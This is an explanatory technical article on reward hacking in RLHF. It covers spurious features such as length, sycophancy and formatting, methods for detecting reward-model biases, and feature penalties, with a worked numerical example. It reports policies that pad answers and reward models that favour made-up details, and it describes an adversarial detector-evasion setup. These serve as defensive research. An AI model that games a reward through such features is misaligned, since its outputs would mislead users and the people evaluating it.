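# Penalising Spurious Features in the Reward During Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

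## Why learned rewards favour the wrong features

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, which gives each response a single score. Finally, they optimise the language model against those scores.

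The reward model's score is an estimate of what people want. Part of it often comes from properties that nobody meant to reward, such as a response's length, its agreement with the user or its confident tone, and training then pushes the language model towards those properties. One group of methods corrects the reward for a specific property of this kind, most simply by subtracting a penalty. Two formulas, one for the reward model and one for the language model trained on it, largely determine what such a correction can and cannot do.

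### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength $p$ and supposes that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ makes the probability depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

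Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response that the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one that the annotator rejected. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model, so that it outputs a score $r$, and then adjust the weights to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

When the two responses score the same, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen response scores three points higher, the probability is 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

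As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so it is harmless that the comparisons do not determine the general level of the reward on each prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, and a larger sample does not settle which is right. If the complete answers in a dataset also happen to be the long ones, a reward model that scores completeness and one that scores length can fit the data equally well. The two models give conflicting scores only on long answers that are not complete, and the data contain few of those.

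### From the score to a policy

In reinforcement learning the thing under training is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

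The first term is the average reward over prompts drawn from a set $\mathcal{D}$ and responses drawn from the policy. $R$ is the reward model's score, also called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the quality that people want. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It uses the KL divergence to measure how much the trained policy differs from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised, whatever feature causes it.

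This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times $e^{R/\beta}$. This formula describes the policy that training moves towards, though real training only approaches it. An algorithm such as PPO or GRPO samples responses, scores them and raises the probability of those that score well. Multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can produce different policies.

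### How length gets in

Length is the standard example of a feature that learned rewards wrongly favour. The usual account is that annotators tend to prefer fuller answers, often with good reason, and the reward model learns to reward length as well as fullness. The policy then pads its answers because it can make them longer more easily than it can make them better. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) described the correlation between reward and length as spurious, and as difficult to deal with while training the reward model, because the preference data doesn't label it.

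When the penalty $\beta$ on drift from the reference policy is small, optimisation can turn a mild preference among annotators into a near-certain choice by the policy. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, but annotators choose the longer one 60 times in 100. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the longer answer scores $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41 points, more than the shorter one. Suppose also that the reference policy produces both equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the longer answer 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $e^{4.05}$, about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the longer answer 98% of the time.

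Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) class padding as "feature-level exploitation", which they consider the most common form. They add that early in training a high score mostly goes with quality, but strong optimisation later pushes the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where superficial features dominate the score.

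Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) observed this padding in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, with PPO, its average response grew from 142 to 341 tokens (words or pieces of words). Overlap with reference summaries, measured by the standard ROUGE-L score, rose only from 22.8 to 24.1. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the trained model a win rate of 56% over the starting model. That figure is hard to interpret because language models used as judges are also known to favour verbose answers.

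Learned rewards can favour the wrong features even without preference data. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a scorer fitted to demonstrations (examples of good responses) instead of comparisons. When the policy was trained against a frozen scorer, its mean response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. In a matched run, the experimenters kept refitting the scorer as the policy changed, and length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, although the scorer still used length as a feature. This suggests that much of the problem comes from keeping the scorer fixed while the policy changes.

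Some reward models are biased towards shorter answers instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models grade-school maths questions, each with a wrong answer and two versions of a correct answer, which averaged 171 and 477 words. A sound reward model should prefer each version to the wrong answer equally often. For all five models, the two rates differed by a statistically significant amount. The oldest model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a bias towards length, penalised verbosity enough to sometimes rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Subtracting a length penalty from such a model's score makes its error worse.

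### Spurious and partially informative features

A spurious feature changes the proxy reward but does not make a response better. The clearest examples are artificial. In one experiment, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) took an existing set of human preferences and added the same sycophantic phrase (one that agrees with or flatters the user) to the start of the chosen response with probability 0.8 and the rejected response with probability 0.2. The phrase played no part in the annotators' choices, but among pairs where only one response has it, that response is the chosen one 16 times in 17, because $0.8 \times 0.8$ is sixteen times $0.2 \times 0.2$. A reward model that fitted these data perfectly would give the phrase a reward of $\log 16$, or about 2.8 points.

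Lamparth and colleagues give a general definition. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be measurable features of a response, such as its length or how confident it sounds, and let $R^{*}$ be the true reward. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R^{*} \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R^{*} \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big]$$

This means that once the prompt and all the other features are known, also learning $\phi_i$ does not change the expected true reward. Here $\mu$ is the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses used to test the reward. Whether a feature is spurious can depend on which responses are in this set. The definition also assumes that a response can vary in one feature while the others stay fixed, which is not always possible. For example, a very short answer cannot contain many exclamation marks.

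Length often doesn't count as spurious under this definition because it is partially informative. It tracks quality when an answer is long because it shows its working, but not when it is long because it repeats itself. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as reflecting several things at once, including how informative, uncertain and sycophantic the answer is. They acknowledge that their two-way division cannot separate the good and bad parts of a feature, and that it may classify length as a feature that matters.

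The main difficulty with penalising length is that longer answers are sometimes better. Suppose, in the earlier example, that on half of all prompts the longer answer includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, and that the reward model cannot detect the step directly. The 0.41 points for length are then the only reward for including it. A penalty that cancels those points removes an undeserved bonus on half the prompts, but it also removes a deserved one on the rest. Fein and colleagues therefore aim for a reward that does not depend on length when correctness is held fixed, rather than one that ignores length altogether. That is a better target, but it requires an answer key, which is available for school maths but not for most open-ended questions.

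### Shaping the reward

Changing a reward function in order to influence what a policy learns is called reward shaping, and the practice is much older than RLHF. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. Their setting is a process with many steps, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. They allow a designer to pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and to add to each step from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

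$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the process discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for language models, the bonuses along a path cancel except for the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Two paths between the same endpoints collect the same total, so the bonus cannot change which of them is better. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any additive bonus of another form may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

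RLHF usually gives one score to a finished response, so the whole response can count as a single step from the prompt to an end state shared by all responses. The bonus is then a number $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. In the formula for the optimal policy, it multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor $e^{b(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are rescaled. In the length example, adding five points to both answers leaves the policy at 98% to 2%.

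A feature penalty has a different form:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\phi(x,y)$$

The feature $\phi$ differs from one response to the next, so the extra factor $e^{-\lambda\phi(x,y)/\beta}$ does not cancel. If the penalty subtracts 0.41 points from the longer answer and none from the shorter, the split returns to 50–50. A feature penalty is supposed to change the optimal policy, because the optimal policy for a faulty reward needs changing. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes shaping as a way to guide learning "without substantially altering the optimal policy" and lists response length among its targets, but a working length penalty does not fit that description.

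A designer who uses such a penalty gives up the 1999 guarantee. The form of the penalty does not ensure that the new optimum is better than the old one; that depends on whether $\phi$ and $\lambda$ match the reward model's actual error. Yang and colleagues also caution that each new term in the reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

### "Adversarial", and other names

Researchers call several of these corrections adversarial, but they use the word in different senses. A feature penalty is adversarial only in the weak sense that it counteracts whatever the policy would gain from the feature. In the simplest case, $\phi$ and $\lambda$ stay fixed and no second model is trained.

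An adversarial loss is applied while training the reward model. A small predictor learns to recover the spurious feature, such as length, from the reward model's internal representation of a response, while the same training run adjusts that representation to make the predictor fail. This does not involve the policy, which may not exist yet.

Beigi and colleagues use the word for a contest that does involve a policy. Their "Hacker" is a language model that searches for responses that score highly on a frozen reward model and escape detection. Their "Auditor" is a detector that reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to distinguish exploits from good answers. After the contest, the Auditor lowers the reward of suspicious responses during ordinary RLHF. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses the word more loosely, for a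 test in which the reward model has to judge wrong answers that flatter the user.

This family of methods has no agreed name. "Debiasing" is perhaps the most common, as in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) emphasises robustness, and *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), which deals with sycophancy, uses the term "reward decomposition". Fein and colleagues call their method "mechanistic reward shaping". Lamparth and colleagues prefer "single-axis mitigation" and, unusually, define their term as any change to a reward that reduces its linear reliance on one chosen feature, meaning the weight of that feature in the best linear approximation to the reward.

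## Finding the features to penalise

Developers have to choose which feature to penalise. In practice, they read the highest-scoring responses, guess what those responses have in common, define a way to score that property and test whether the reward depends on it. Length and sycophancy are sensible features to test first, since Fein and colleagues found both biases, along with overconfidence, in current reward models. Other biases are so odd that developers are unlikely to think of looking for them.

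### From a suspicion to a score

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) sampled responses to each prompt from several open models, scored them with a reward model, and asked another language model which attributes appeared more often in the high-scoring responses. They did not tell this language model that the aim was to find biases, because it might then have listed biases it already knew from its training data.

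The next step is to express the suspected feature as a number $\phi(x,y)$. For length this is a token count, and for a stock phrase a text search is enough. For sycophancy or confidence, developers usually ask a language model whether the response shows the property. Such a score can easily measure something other than what its name suggests. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) checked for this by giving a language model 300 pairs of responses for each feature and having it mark which response in each pair better fitted the feature's description. They dropped any description whose marks did not correlate significantly with the feature's values.

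### Testing whether the reward depends on it

The easiest test correlates the feature with the reward across responses to many different prompts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses this pooled correlation to train a reward model. One term of the loss sums the squared correlations between the reward and each listed feature over a batch.

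Correlations pooled across prompts can mislead because prompts differ. Suppose an easy prompt has answers of 100 and 120 words, which score 1.0 and 0.8, and a hard prompt has answers of 400 and 420 words, which score 3.0 and 2.8. The pooled correlation between length and reward is 0.99, yet on each prompt the shorter answer scores higher. The policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt, so this reward would train it to write shorter answers, and a length penalty based on the pooled correlation would shorten them further.

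The covariance (the unscaled form of the correlation) splits exactly into a part within prompts and a part between them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, R) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, R \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid x]\big)$$

The second part doesn't affect the optimal policy, for the same reason that adding a bonus $b(x)$ to every response doesn't. To isolate the first part, a developer samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the prompt's average from both the feature and the reward before correlating them.

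Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting for length bias can nearly remove the pooled correlation between length and reward while leaving correlations within prompts. They applied a published correction to five reward models and measured the result on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The average magnitude of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five models ended with negative correlations, three of them larger in magnitude than before the correction. On grade-school maths problems, all five models ended with positive within-prompt correlations, four of them larger than before.

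A within-prompt correlation still can't show what causes the higher score. Longer answers to the same question tend to be more complete as well, and the reward model may be responding only to that. The usual way to separate the two is to rewrite a response so that only the feature changes, and then compare the two scores. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a simple version, in which the same content appears once with Markdown formatting and once as plain text, and the difference in score measures the bias towards formatting. Wang and colleagues define the strength of a bias towards any attribute $A$ in the same way, as an average over prompts $x$ and rewritten pairs $i$:

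$$\mathcal{R}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x, y^{i}_{A=1}) - R(x, y^{i}_{A=0})\big]$$

Their measurements on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, show that the measured effect of formatting depends on the prompts. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, turning a response into a list changed its score by 0.02 points on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, the same change raised the score by 2.30 points. Bold text raised the score by 0.39 points on the broad mixture and by 1.04 on the how-to prompts. A developer who tested only the broad mixture would conclude that list formatting does not affect this model's scores.

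A rewriter may change more than it should. Wang and colleagues asked for minimal edits that kept the length and content roughly the same, steered their search away from attributes that would need major changes, and used rewriters from three different companies in the hope that their side effects would differ. These precautions work well for bold text but poorly for length, because doubling the length of an answer requires adding either content or padding. If the rewriter adds content, the test no longer isolates length, and if it adds padding, the test measures only the reward for padding.

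### When features occur together

Rewrites test one feature at a time. When several suspects tend to occur together, a regression can divide the credit among them. Lamparth and colleagues call the result linear reliance. They list all the features in a vector $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)^\top$ and find the weighted sum of them that best fits the reward over the audit distribution $\mu$. The weights are

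$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Phi R]$$

The second factor contains each feature's raw association with the reward. The first adjusts for the associations among the features themselves.

For example, let $\phi_1$ be length and $\phi_2$ completeness, both standardised to have mean zero and variance one. Suppose that their correlation is 0.5 and that their covariances with the reward are 0.5 and 0.4. The weights then satisfy

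$$g_1 + 0.5\,g_2 = 0.5, \qquad 0.5\,g_1 + g_2 = 0.4$$

and the solution is $g_1 = 0.4$ and $g_2 = 0.2$. Of length's covariance of 0.5 with the reward, 0.4 belongs to length itself. The remaining 0.1, which is $0.5 \times 0.2$, arises because longer answers tend to be more complete.

A developer who subtracts $0.5\,\phi_1$ from the reward therefore removes too much. The weight on length becomes −0.1, so the shorter of two equally complete answers now scores higher. This mistake is easy to miss because the covariance between length and the corrected reward is zero. Subtracting $0.4\,\phi_1$ instead leaves a covariance of 0.1, which is correct because a reward for completeness should correlate with length if complete answers tend to be longer.

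The result depends on which features are on the list. If the developer leaves out completeness, the regression gives length a weight of 0.5, and the excessive correction looks correct. Such omissions are a real danger because features are often related in ways people wouldn't guess. Lamparth and colleagues found that advice endorsing the user tended to be shorter than other advice. Adding every conceivable feature doesn't solve the problem, because two features that nearly duplicate each other make the weights unstable.

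Like pooled correlation, linear reliance mixes differences within prompts with differences between them. Lamparth and colleagues therefore give a version that first centres the reward and the features by subtracting each prompt's average. A feature whose weight is large without centring but small with it mostly reflects differences between prompts, so there is little reason to penalise it. Both versions describe associations in one set of responses, and the weights can change when the policy starts producing different responses.

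### Searching without a suspicion

Some methods still start from a list of known biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses seven predefined attributes, chosen because earlier studies had found that reward models and language-model judges respond to length, formatting, confidence, agreement and similar properties. Other researchers try to discover the biases from data.

Movva and colleagues look for spurious features in the human preference data, before anyone trains a reward model. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and take the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each input using only a few features from a larger set. Here it reduces each difference to about four active features out of 32. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is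 strongly active and describes that feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

These features predict annotators' choices fairly well. Their average AUC over seven datasets is 0.672 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1). A reward model fine-tuned on the same data reaches 0.766, so the 32 features may miss some biases. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so their findings concern more subjective conversations.

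Some of the features are plausible targets for reward hacking. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, Markdown formatting raises a response's win rate by 19 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowers the win rate by 14 points. Annotators there may have wanted an answer when one was possible, but a reward model could learn to penalise all uncertainty. Preferences also conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes the datasets can't assume that a feature has the same effect in each.

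An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to summarise a preference dataset as a set of written principles. When Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, theirs found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for simple patterns, such as length thresholds and counts of list items, that separate good responses from bad ones in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It recovered signals from length, formatting and apologetic refusals. It also tested 95 candidate patterns on the precise instruction-following subset and found nothing, which could mean either that the subset has no superficial signals or that patterns of this kind can't express them.

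These searches show what a reward model could learn from the data, but researchers have to query the model to find out what it did learn. Wang and colleagues do this, and count an attribute as a bias only if adding it raises the reward but a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it in more than half of comparisons. Their search keeps the attributes that do best on these two criteria, asks a language model for variations on them, and repeats.

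One search began with "contains minor spelling or typographical errors" because a sampled response contained a typo. The reward model gave lower scores for typos and for the next variation, repeated words, but higher scores for extra spaces between words. By the fourth step the search had reached triple spacing, which raised the score by 0.41 points, although Claude chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. Another search, on questions about invented events, led the researchers to test whether the reward model gives higher scores for made-up details. Adding plausible false details to an answer raised the answer's score by 2.52 points on average.

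Of 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. However, the method requires the two to disagree, so it will discard any bias that Claude shares with the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates explanations for the reward model's scores and tests them with altered responses. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it identified six suspected mechanisms, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Such a small sample could easily miss rarer biases.

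### Are easily detected features more dangerous?

A search can return more candidates than a developer has time to test. The developer could rank them by how easily the language model already detects them, because training may favour features that are easier to detect. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this hypothesis on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*.

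The researchers trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews. The reward favoured a positive continuation if the prompt contained a target feature and a negative one otherwise. Each prompt could also contain a spurious feature that usually accompanied the target. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. To measure how easily GPT-2 could detect a feature, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise it and calculated the number of bits needed to transmit the labels together with the classifier. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs fewer bits.

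In the first experiment, the two features appeared either together or not at all, so the model could do equally well in training by relying on either one. Cruz and colleagues then tested it on prompts that contained only one of them. Its reward was higher in tasks where the target feature was easier to detect relative to the spurious one, which suggests that it had relied on whichever was easier to detect.

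They next added counterexamples, which were training prompts with the spurious feature but not the target. When the target was very easy to detect, the model handled such prompts correctly even with none in training. In three progressively harder tasks, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. Even then, the model often failed on prompts with the target but not the spurious feature, which it had never seen in training.

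These results are only indirectly relevant to feature penalties. The features were in the prompts rather than the responses, each task had only one spurious feature, and the reward always followed the target. The experiment therefore shows how a policy can learn the wrong rule from a correct reward, whereas a feature penalty is meant to fix an incorrect reward. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature.

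Later work on larger models is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models and found significant differences in the human values they favour. They argue that reward models inherit representations from the language models they start as. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that adjusts a language model's internal features to fit human preferences. The add-on disproportionately adjusted features for style and formatting over those for concepts related to alignment. This may be because style is easier to detect or because it predicts the preferences better, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It is reasonable to test easily detected features first, but ease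 of detection is weak evidence that a feature is spurious.

### Deciding whether a feature deserves a penalty

A feature can pass every statistical test and still be worth rewarding. In one of the ten biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed, users ask for agreement with a conspiracy theory, and the reward model favours answers suggesting that they speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Claude preferred answers without the suggestion, and the finding also passed the researchers' manual check. Many people would still consider the suggestion appropriate, at least for some users. Whether to penalise it depends on what the developer wants the model to do, so a correlation isn't enough to decide.

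Length presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Movva and colleagues found that annotators prefer direct, concrete answers with specific details even when length is held constant. When they dropped the control for length, features resembling length appeared among the preferences. This suggests that length and useful detail overlap, but it isn't conclusive, because when both increase together we can't determine from a regression which one annotators had in mind.

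More comparisons of the same kind would not resolve this, because a comparison records which answer won but not why. Asking annotators for their reasons helps a little. In one dataset with written explanations, Movva and colleagues found that 60% of explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. But many explanations are brief, and people are often wrong about why they chose something.

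Other methods rely on assumptions. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* assumes that hidden spurious and non-spurious factors jointly generate the data, and proves that it can recover the non-spurious ones under that model. Lamparth and colleagues describe adding pairs that contain responses written for other prompts and labelling those responses as losers. A long, confident answer to the wrong question then loses, so the reward model is less likely to learn to reward length and confidence alone. This method's guarantee assumes a particular causal structure. Neither method's assumptions can be verified from the preference data.

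Direct evidence about quality is better where developers can get it. For maths problems they can use an answer key, and for open-ended questions they can show people both versions from a paired rewrite and ask whether the added feature helped. A penalty is easiest to justify when the feature raises the reward among responses to the same prompt, people see no benefit from it, and both results hold on the kinds of prompt the policy will train on. If a feature helps on some prompts but not others, as lists do, the penalty should apply only where the feature doesn't help.

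Sometimes correcting the data is better than penalising a feature. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on the data might score such responses lower even when a user asks about sustainability. Adding examples where the topic is relevant would address this more directly than a fixed adjustment to the reward. On LMArena, the problem was the labels, since users often voted for harmful answers over refusals. A reward model trained on those votes chose correctly on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this preference most strongly,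 accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the benchmark.

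## Subtracting a penalty from the reward

A feature penalty leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts each score before the policy trains on it:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,S(x,y)$$

Here $S$ is the feature's score, written $\phi$ in the earlier formula, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the number of reward points subtracted per unit of $S$. Developers can add this term in a few lines of code. Choosing $\lambda$ is much harder, and some training algorithms largely cancel the effect of that choice.

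### How the penalty enters training

At each training step, the reward model scores the policy's responses, then a second function computes $S$ for each one. The training program subtracts $\lambda S$ from each response's reward, and PPO or GRPO updates the policy using only the difference. The KL penalty applies as before.

Besides a token count or a language model's rating, $S$ can be the output of a classifier trained to recognise the feature, or of a linear probe. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the reward model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a response. This adds almost no computation, because the reward model has to process the response anyway.

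The size of $\lambda$ means nothing without the units of $S$. Lamparth and colleagues measure length in hundreds of tokens, so $\lambda = 4$ takes four points off for every extra hundred. The zero point of $S$, by contrast, makes no difference. *AutoRule* (2025), which trains language models on rewards built from written rules, subtracts

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{length}}{300}\right) - \frac{1}{2}$$

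and calls 300 tokens the target length. But the constant ½ is the same for every response, so it has no effect on the optimal policy. What remains is a charge of one point per 600 tokens, which pushes a 200-token answer to become shorter just as hard as a 900-token one.

A penalty term still has an effect when it is spread over the tokens of a response. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds the change in a learned potential at each token and argues from the 1999 theorem on reward shaping that the best policy stays the same. Without discounting, that is true only if every finished response has the same potential. Otherwise, the changes add up to another feature term, which alters the best policy.

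Researchers had already subtracted a penalty of this form outside language models. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) showed a user the highest-scoring behaviour of a partly trained agent and let the user mark the unwanted parts. They trained a network to predict how often the user would mark a given stretch of behaviour, and subtracted $\lambda$ times its prediction from the reward in the next round of training. In their driving task, the original reward did not penalise lane changes, and the user marked stretches with more than two lane changes in five steps. They report that the method corrected the faulty reward in this task and two others, although the users were simulated.

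### A probe for sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, gave an early description of the method for language models. They studied a form of sycophancy that is easy to provoke. When a user asks for comments on a poem, the model is more positive if the user claims to like it and less positive if the user claims to dislike it.

They assembled about 400 examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and used 80% of them to train the probe. The first examples were multiple-choice questions about opinions. A probe trained only on these classified all agreement as sycophantic, even agreement that the earth is round. So they added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong. The rest were open-ended questions and comments on poems. For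 open-ended answers, the probe takes as input the reward model's activations averaged over all the response's tokens. Its score is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. After trying every layer of the reward model, they chose layer 16, where the probe classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly.

To set $\lambda$, they generated 32 comments on each poem in a calibration set. For each poem $t$ they computed the standard deviation of the probe's score, $\sigma_S(t)$, and of the reward, $\sigma_R(t)$. They then chose $\lambda$ so that, averaged over poems,

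$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\lambda\,\sigma_S(t)\big] = 0.75\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[\sigma_R(t)\big]$$

The penalty therefore varies three-quarters as much as the reward among comments on the same poem, so the original reward remains dominant. If the average spread is 1.2 for the reward and 3 for the score, then $\lambda = 0.75 \times 1.2 / 3 = 0.3$.

They tested the penalised reward with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems under three conditions: the user gave no opinion, liked the poem or disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each opinion made the chosen comment more positive than the comment chosen when the user gave no opinion. The "positivity gap" is the percentage of poems for which liking had this effect minus the percentage for which disliking did. It is about zero if the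 user's opinion has no effect on the model's comments and 100 if the model is completely sycophantic.

When the experimenters selected comments with UltraRM, an open reward model, the gap widened as N increased, but subtracting the penalty first made it narrow instead. They repeated the test on 100 poems with a smaller reward model, Starling-RM. Selecting by its original reward already narrowed the gap, and subtracting the penalty narrowed it further. The penalty thus reduces sycophancy whether or not the reward model favours sycophantic comments.

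Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N instead of reinforcement learning because it is easier to run. Best-of-N can only select from responses that the policy already writes, so their test could not show whether a trained policy would learn to write comments that get a low score from the probe for reasons other than a lack of sycophancy. They also left measuring any loss of performance to future work, so it is unclear whether the comments remained useful. This is a concern because every non-sycophantic comment on a poem in the training data was neutral in tone. A probe could do well on these examples by detecting neutrality, and a model that commented blandly on every poem would have a gap close to zero.

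### How strong the penalty should be

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A is the best answer and fairly short, B is decent but padded, C is long and worthless, and D is a one-line reply of little use whose length rounds to zero. The reward model's score is the true quality plus 0.5 per unit of length $S$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{2R'}$. The right-hand columns show these probabilities at four values of $\lambda$.

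| Response | Quality | Length | Reward | Reference | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.6 | 5 | 3.1 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.16 | <0.01 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | <0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| **Expected quality** | | | | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

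Without a penalty, training makes the policy worse than the reference policy, because the length bonus raises the combined probability of B and C to 86%. As $\lambda$ rises, this bonus shrinks and probability moves to A. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty cancels the bonus exactly, so $R'$ equals quality. Above 0.5 the penalty exceeds the bonus, and the policy loses reward even for length it needs. At $\lambda = 1$, A loses two points for its length and D loses none, so D scores 0.3 points higher than A and gets 57% of the probability. Expected quality falls to slightly below its level before training.

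Expected quality peaks at 0.826 near $\lambda = 0.53$, slightly above the value that cancels the bias exactly. With exact cancellation, the optimal policy maximises quality minus the KL term, so a slightly larger penalty can raise expected quality by removing some of the probability that B and C inherit from the reference policy. The difference is negligible here, but even a perfect estimate of the bias doesn't give the $\lambda$ that maximises expected quality.

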